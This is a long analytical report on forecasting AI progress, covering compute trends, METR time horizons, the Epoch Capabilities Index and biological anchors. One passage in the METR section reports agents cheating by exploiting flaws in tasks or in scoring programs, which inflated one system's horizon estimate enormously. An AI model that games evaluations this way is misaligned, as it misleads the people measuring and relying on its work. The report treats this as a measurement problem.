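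All three rates are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If the errors were independent and partly cancelled, the ten-year range would shrink to between 10^7.7 and 10^13.8. About 60% of the remaining variance would come from algorithms and less than 4% from hardware, so better data on chip prices would hardly improve the forecast. But the errors are probably not independent. A fall in investment would leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments, which could slow progress in algorithms too. Correlated errors like these would widen the range again, back towards the original one.

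### Physical limits up to 2030

Growth in computing power depends on the supply of electricity and chips as well as on money. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated the largest training run that each possible limit would allow. The computation used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that trend continued, a training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took.

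| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays in computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a run on trend was likely to be possible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips.

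The electricity estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and needed about 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, the use of 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1. That is 6 gigawatts, enough for roughly six million American homes.

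Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have 90 gigawatts of power in 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 of them. The best-supplied company could then devote about a quarter of the remaining 30 gigawatts, or 8 gigawatts, to one training run, which leaves little to spare. Epoch AI assumed that demand from other uses would grow by 8% a year, but it also cites forecasts of 11%. At 11%, the company would have only about 5.5 gigawatts, slightly less than it needs, unless data centre owners gave AI priority.

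Growth in computing power becomes much harder to sustain after 2030. By mid-2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 28% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured between 2010 and 2024, AI's electricity use nearly doubles every year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would take about seven years for AI to need as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Projecting the current growth in computing power to 2036 therefore means assuming a very large improvement in energy efficiency as well as a great deal of spending.

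AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors busy, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. In 2024 Epoch AI expected these two steps to limit chip production and their capacity to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that they also limited output in 2025, more than the processors themselves did. These shortages can ease faster than a shortage of electricity, because companies can add packaging lines within a couple of years, while Epoch AI found that new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten.

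### Construction times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in computing power will slow because larger projects take longer, even if investors remain willing to pay. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months, and building a large data centre takes one to three years. At about $300 billion of investment, the world needs new chip factories, which take four or five years to build. The article estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning an AI model and releasing it.

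OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for construction times moves the date to about 2035. A single two-year delay would move it only to 2032, but Epoch AI assumes that investors build in stages and wait to see what each stage earns before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate.

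That assumption may be too strict. Investors could judge an AI system from early test results, and companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. xAI installed its first large cluster, Colossus, in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt at 2.1 years, near the bottom of the two to three years the article had assumed for that size.

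### What has changed since 2024

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again concluded that growth could continue to 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much computation as the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Epoch AI researchers and others, extrapolated the growth of the largest systems to 2030 and reached the same cost, for a system with 2 million chips that needs 9 gigawatts of power.

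These forecasts agree, but they aren't independent. They use much of the same data, and Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind base much of their calculation on Epoch AI's work. Google DeepMind also commissioned *AI in 2030* and paid for the study by Ho and colleagues.

The growth in training runs also depends on using a rising share of the world's AI computing capacity, which can't continue indefinitely. *AI in 2030* projects that computation for training will grow four- to fivefold a year while total capacity grows only 2.3-fold. This is possible because a leading run used only about 2.5% of that capacity in 2025. If runs don't get longer, the largest will need a quarter of the world's AI chips by 2028 or 2029 and all of them between 2030 and 2032. Longer runs would postpone this, but Epoch AI doubts that developers will train one model for more than a year, because their methods would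 be out of date before training finished.

The trend has held so far. *Trends in AI* reports that training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. Two more doublings would bring the record to 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach only 3.7 million by then. Growth will therefore slow unless an even larger site is built by that date.

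### How far ahead each input can be projected

No formula gives the right period for each input, but construction times, budgets and the length of the records suggest these limits:

| Input | How far to project it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | Two to three years | Much of it is already on order or under construction |
| Investment | About two years | Companies announce budgets, but later growth depends on what AI earns |
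| Largest training run | To about 2029 | Its share of the world's chips cannot keep growing |
| Computing power per dollar | About ten years, as a range | The record is long, but the end of a particular method can slow it |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Two to three years, as a wide range | Estimates of its past rate already disagree widely |

At illustrative rates of 1.3-fold and 1.7-fold a year, hardware improves between 14-fold and 200-fold in ten years, which is still precise enough to be useful. At 2-fold and 6-fold a year, algorithms improve anywhere from 8-fold to 216-fold in only three years.

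Forecasters should therefore publish their estimates of physical computing power and effective compute separately. In 2029 anyone will be able to check the first estimate by counting the chips, but checking the second will still require an estimate of k.

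## Projecting measured AI capability

Forecasters can avoid estimating k, the link between training computation and capability, by measuring what AI systems do and projecting those measurements. The two measures they use most are METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per system. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has called METR's tasks the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

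### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take many steps on its own. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), trouble stringing many steps together seems to cause more of agents' failures than lack of knowledge does. If so, the time a task takes a person should be a good guide to how hard it is for an agent, and METR found that this time predicted agents' success well.

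METR starts by timing people on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Its January 2026 set has 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to over 20 hours. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and usually gives them the same instructions as the AI agents. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that they earn extra for speed or success, and that they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human time, a researcher estimates the length.

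Each AI system then attempts every task six to eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. METR fits h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h·(1/4)^(1/β).

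In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.58, which gives these chances of success:

| Length of task for a person | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
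| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is shallow, so a horizon of about five hours is not a sharp limit. The chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

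When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than the people whose times define the horizon.

### How the slope depends on the window

METR then plots the logarithm of h against release date for the systems that led the field when they came out, and fits a straight line. In January 2026 it published three doubling times, each for data starting in a different year.

| Data since | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
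|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

None of these is clearly the right one. The trend line from 2019 covers the longest period, but its early part depends on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR never retested on the new tasks. METR tested only 11 leading systems on those tasks, so the line from 2024 depends on very few points. METR's range for the 2023 figure is already wide, from 107 to 161 days.

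The choice of tasks also changes the slope. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days for data since 2023 and 109 days for data since 2024. The new tasks steepened the trend by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

There is also reason to doubt that the steepest slope will last. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* interprets the recent data as roughly tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets.

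The speedup may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that systems must solve without external tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change there.

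### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers more ground than METR's tasks, but a point on it is harder to interpret than an hour. Epoch AI has to compare systems that took different tests, much as a school might compare two pupils who sat different exams by using the results of pupils who sat both. It assumes that a system's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results at once. The scale is arbitrary, like the scale of an IQ test. Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

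The next table shows the expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with α = 0.1.

| Capability (C) | Easier benchmark (D = 140) | Harder benchmark (D = 170) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 50% |

The easier benchmark alone would suggest that progress had nearly stopped by 170, while the harder one alone would suggest that it was speeding up. The index rises by ten points at each step, so it can keep rising after systems have mastered the old benchmarks, as long as researchers keep making harder ones.

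The best ECI score has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially. The two trends are compatible. METR's curve can be rewritten as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

which has the same form as the ECI formula, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. If both measures track the same progress, a steady yearly rise in C goes with a steady yearly rise in ln h, and a steady rise in ln h is exponential growth in h.

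Forecasters can convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR's time horizons. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. These rates agree with METR's trends, which is reassuring but not independent evidence, because the conversion rate comes from the same systems that METR tested.

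Ho and colleagues' formula, C = k·ln F + b, may explain why the ECI line is straight. Capability depends on the logarithm of training computation, so exponential growth in computation produces a steady rise in capability. With their k of 0.168, fivefold annual growth in computation adds about 0.27 a year on their scale, and better algorithms add about 0.30. If computation grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, capability would rise about 20% more slowly. A forecaster who extends the ECI line beyond 2029 therefore assumes either that training runs will keep growing fivefold a year or that algorithms will make up the difference.

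### Does capability have a unit?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to drawing trend lines through benchmark scores at all. He argues that one point on a benchmark may be a tiny improvement in ability or a giant one, whereas one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. An AI system that could make scientific breakthroughs even occasionally would transform the world, and improving its success rate would matter less. Benchmark scores may only rank systems, which is not enough to show whether progress is speeding up.

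The ECI illustrates this objection. Suppose Epoch AI published 2^(C/5) instead of C and changed its formula to match. The new index would fit every benchmark result exactly as well and rank every system in the same order, but steady progress of 14 points a year would become a doubling every 4.3 months. No test result could show which index measured the true amount of capability, so a claim that AI became "twice as capable" last year has no definite meaning.

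Lewis's objection applies less to a forecast that AI will pass a specific test by a specific date, because whether it passes by then doesn't depend on the scale. But the forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to extend the trend, and people who agree on every past result can get different dates by drawing straight lines on different scales. They can compare the scales by checking how well a straight line on each would have predicted later results, the same out-of-sample test that Farmer and Lafond applied to costs.

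Two hours is twice one hour in every field, but equal ratios of human time don't always correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI, which the forecast needs. Nguyen and Fithian found, for example, that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve whose shape comes from the data, to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curve was close to straight outside that range, and the resulting horizons better predicted results held back from the fit.

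Leading systems crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 60 minutes. Fitting a trend line from 2023 assumes that progress through this stretch was typical, so the line may be too steep for projections that start at many hours.

A rough check is to use only systems already past the flat stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days, so growth is still faster than the slow trend of 2019 even without the flat stretch. But two points are too few for a reliable trend. METR's range is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Pairing the low end of one range with the high end of the other gives doubling times from 60 to 400 days.

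### From 16 hours to a working month

A month of work is about 167 hours, based on a working year of 2,000 hours. Forecasters often use a month-long task as a target because many software and research projects take about that long. The task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55. If D is the doubling time, the wait from a horizon of h hours to one of 167 hours is

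D × log₂(167/h).

From 16 hours, the horizon has to double 3.38 times.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Days at D = 196.5 | Days at D = 130.8 | Days at D = 88.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.30 | 844 | 562 | 381 |
| 16 hours | 3.38 | 665 | 443 | 300 |
| 55 hours | 1.60 | 315 | 210 | 142 |

Counting from the end of March 2026, the middle row gives January 2028, June 2027 and January 2027, and the whole table runs from August 2026 to July 2028. Changing the slope moves the date by a year if the starting horizon is fixed at 16 hours, and varying the starting horizon across its range moves it by almost as much if the slope is fixed at 130.8 days. A forecaster who gives a range for the slope but starts every line at 16 hours therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

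These dates are for a 50% chance of success. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, a quarter of the 16 hours at 50%, so reaching a working month at 80% takes two more doublings, or another 177 to 393 days. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly reflects a few failures on easy tasks.

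### How firm is the starting figure?

All of these projections start near the upper end of what METR's January tasks could measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just five of those, and none was longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a system passes nearly every task, its results would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 100.

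METR calculates its ranges by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. The ranges reflect the chance involved in which tasks are in the set, which typically makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Other errors come from how METR fits the curve.

In March 2026 METR corrected one of these. Its program included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For a system that passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake lengthened the horizons of recent systems. Correcting it cut some of them by 20%. In the projection, a 20% cut adds a third of a doubling, which takes one to two months.

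Failing easy tasks can raise a system's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. The formula treats such failures as nearly impossible for so strong a system, so the best fit is a shallower curve with a longer horizon. When a METR analyst changed all the results on those short tasks to passes, the estimate fell to nine hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

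A few tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out reduced the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to a little over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks.

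The human times are also noisy. METR's analyst estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded tasks are probably shorter than their recorded times, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by about 30%, but the analyst couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

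People's failed attempts have the opposite effect. METR leaves them out when it averages task times, so a task that most participants failed can look short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

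The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every time horizon is wrong by the same factor c, the trend line on a log scale shifts by log c but keeps its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks as tasks get longer. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its best people, whose times would make those tasks look too short. Nobody outside METR has the data to check.

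Cheating can change the result more than any of these. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in a task or in the program that scores it, and METR's reviewers look for such runs. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheats counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as passes. A third way of scoring them gave 71 hours. AI had already passed a working month by the highest estimate, but was still between 11 and 25 months away from it by the lowest, at METR's three rates.

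To measure how much useful work an agent can do, a forecaster should count cheating as failure, because an employer gains nothing from it. This can understate the agent's ability, since an agent that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. METR said the figures were not robust, and 11.3 hours is the safest of them only for a forecaster who would rather predict a capability too late than too early.

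### Longer tasks

METR published its results on longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI systems can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

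The horizon has to double 2.06 times to grow from 40 hours to 167. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes a little over seven months. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, so the projected date is mid-April 2027. Doubling the starting horizon moves the date 3.6 months earlier, to late December 2026, and halving it moves the date 3.6 months later, to early August 2027.

April 2027 is a better central estimate than any single date in the earlier table, because a set with tasks longer than a week can show where a system with a one-week horizon starts to fail. The doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is also close to the 113-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, so the slowdown that the LessWrong post predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not yet appeared. But "about a working week" is a round number from a news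 report, and METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks. Such estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long, because timing five people on a month-long task would take five months of skilled work for a single data point.

The update's results on judgement are less encouraging. The systems failed to design useful tests of AI and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the poor results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

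### The choice of tasks

Critics of METR's chart mostly accept the recorded results but object that the tasks are unlike most work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. In an ordinary workplace, tasks depend on one another, people deal with colleagues and customers, and goals change along the way. Sometimes nobody has defined the task, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

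METR concedes most of this. It compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers, who know little about the project when they begin. An expert already familiar with the work might finish up to ten times faster, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A 167-hour task could take such an expert about two days. AI would then need 3.3 more doublings to reach tasks that take the expert a full month, which would take another year at 3.6 months per doubling.

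METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six AI systems real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). AI companies' records of their own research also imply much shorter horizons than METR's.

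METR's main defence is that horizons it measured in other fields showed similar exponential growth, although their levels were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If agents' horizons for some kind of work are shorter by a constant factor, they will reach any given level after a fixed delay. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a field whose horizons are 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years.

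The defence depends on that factor staying constant. It could grow in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, because trial-and-error training is harder to apply there. The delay would then grow too. METR's new judgement tasks could eventually show whether this is happening, but establishing a trend will take several generations of AI systems.

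## Getting from a projected number to a claim about superintelligence

If AI systems reach month-long tasks on METR's tests in April 2027, forecasters will still have to work out what else those systems can do. A hardware trend gives operations per second, and a time-horizon trend gives task length in hours. Neither trend shows how many operations or hours it takes to equal a human researcher, or to be far better than one, so forecasters have to choose a threshold. They have mostly tried the computing power of the human brain and a task length that seems long enough for research.

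### The brain as a threshold

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second.

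Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his low estimate and got his high one by counting signals. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with perhaps 5,000 connections each. Signals cross each connection about 100 times a second, and Bostrom allowed five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. His count includes every signal, whether or not a program would have to reproduce it, while Moravec estimated only the computing power needed to do the same job. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, which took 10 to 15 years when processor speed doubled every 12 to 18 months.

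Both figures are for running a mind, but modern AI systems also need training. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train a transformative system. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Computation needed for training | Weight |
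|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs while growing to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Enough for a roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | Enough for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
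| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10% |

She left the last 10% for the possibility that training would take more than any of these.

The lifetime figure comes from multiplying 10^15 operations per second by a billion seconds, or about 30 years, which gives 10^24 operations. For evolution, she estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment perform 10^25 operations per second between them. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41. The neural-network anchors lie between these extremes and follow the formula

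training operations = F × H × N,

where F is the number of operations the network performs per second, N is the number of training examples and H is how many seconds it has to run to get feedback on one example. (Cotra called H the "horizon", but it is not METR's time horizon.) Suppose F is 10^16 and N is 10^14. Training then takes 10^30 operations if feedback comes after one second, about 10^35 if it comes after a day and 3 × 10^37 if it comes after a year. Nobody knew which of these described the training of a useful scientist, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of 30 million.

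Cotra turned operations into dates by projecting hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, then working out when each anchor would become affordable. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years, a 10-fold to 32-fold reduction per decade. At the threefold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the reduction is 59,000-fold. That is at least 1,800 times larger than hers, which matters about as much as changing H from one second to half an hour. A forecast from biological anchors therefore depends on the same disputed rates as any other projection of effective compute, and on the biology as well.

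Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that brains and computers use computation differently, just as they use power differently. How much computation a mind needs depends on the algorithm, so a researcher who doesn't know the algorithm can't work out the amount from biology.

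Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors more for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. Evolution found a way to produce human thought with a brain's resources through a finite amount of blind search, so developers should not need a larger search than that. This reasoning gives only an upper limit on the computation required, because a cleverly designed system might need far less computation than a brain. The limit is also very high, at 10^41 operations, which is 500 billion times the training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

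GPT-4's training has already tested the lifetime anchor. It took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the lifetime figure, and did not produce a system with the abilities of a 30-year-old. Yudkowsky's objection holds up well against anyone who expected AGI at 10^24 operations, but Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5%.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, used the brain as a list of sufficient conditions instead. A neural network should be able to do any cognitive task that people can do if it has

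- 10^15 operations per second to run on,
- 10^24 operations of training,
- as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime, and
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

Developers can already meet all but the last of these requirements for most tasks. The brain's learning algorithm has to fit in the genome, so it must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, and thermodynamics limits the search evolution could have made for it to 10^45 operations.

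Erdil then estimated the chance of finding such an algorithm by 2030. He guessed that AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total so far, and that this total would grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumed that the total needed to find the algorithm was equally likely to fall within any power of ten between the present total and 10^45. Starting from 10^30, developers would cover three of the 15 remaining powers of ten by 2030, which gives a 20% chance. He halved this to a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 because the model might be wrong, but he expected the true chance to be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

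Starting from 10^26 lowers the 20% to 16%, and replacing Erdil's 10^45 with Cotra's 10^41 raises it to 27%. So the estimate isn't very sensitive to the biological figures, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely. Someone who thought success was much more likely near the top of the range could accept all of those figures and still put the chance by 2030 close to zero.

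### A month of work as a threshold

A time horizon seems to avoid these problems because it measures work that AI systems have done. In the LessWrong essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, Adam Scholl (2025) writes that METR's original study suggested AI systems might need a horizon of tens of hours to automate much of AI research and a horizon of a month to cause catastrophic harm to society.

Forecasters who use a task length of a month or a year reason roughly as follows. Many of the tasks in a research project are short, but people are still needed for the parts that can't be divided, such as taking one idea through a series of failed experiments to a result. That might take one person a month, and a whole line of research might take a year. A system that can complete any month-long task from a written brief could therefore run such projects without a researcher in charge.

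The word "any" is a problem because METR measures success on its own set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raised this problem in 2025, when the leading horizon was about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people were still writing their own. Some may have been slow to adopt AI. But if a one-hour horizon didn't mean AI could do most one-hour tasks, a one-month horizon won't necessarily mean it can do most month-long ones.

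Systems have since passed METR's suggested threshold of tens of hours, with mixed results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers could disagree about whether this is substantial automation of AI research, because METR suggested its threshold without giving a test for deciding.

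The success rate is another weak point. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. If a project requires five tasks to all succeed, a system that succeeds at each half the time will finish 3% of such projects. At 80% per task it will finish 33%, and at 99% it will finish 95%.

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate if someone can recognise a good result. With five independent attempts at a task, each with a 50% chance, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. But attempts by the same system are not independent. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon, so more attempts would not have raised its success rate on them much above two-thirds. Checking the results can also be slow. A program can check a mathematical proof quickly, but a colleague can take weeks to find the flaw in a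 month of experiments.

Scholl's main objection is that the time a task takes doesn't measure how hard it is. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Scholl also argues that tasks with precise, automatic checks tend to be easier, because someone already knows what a solution looks like. Developers can train AI most easily on these tasks. He compares forecasting transformative AI from such tasks to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict when people would reach the Moon.

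One defender replied in the comments that METR had found an empirical regularity, much like scaling laws, which also predict well without a theory to explain them. The trend was similar for tidy and messy tasks. These are good reasons to extend the trend in horizons, but they give less support to the conversion, because a scaling law predicts a model's error rate, not what the model will be able to do at that rate. Another commenter pointed out that AI minds may differ so much from human ones that a good measure for AI need not make sense for people. That answers Scholl's complaint that nobody could describe Isaac Newton by a time horizon, but it also weakens the case for using human working time to judge what an AI system can do.

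### What company records show

AI companies can check the conversion directly, because their researchers give agents real work every day. In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared records of this work with the task lengths implied by the systems' capability scores. Naam found that agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were about six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* forecast, since revised, was more than 100 times too high.

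Naam raised OpenAI's figure in the agents' favour, to allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

OpenAI's published figures provide a rough check. The first two rows of this table are from OpenAI's November report. The other two come from fitting METR's success formula to the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

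| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's, but the closeness is partly luck, because the figure comes from extending a curve to tasks far shorter than those it was fitted to. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. If it had been 37%, the horizon would have been 10 minutes.

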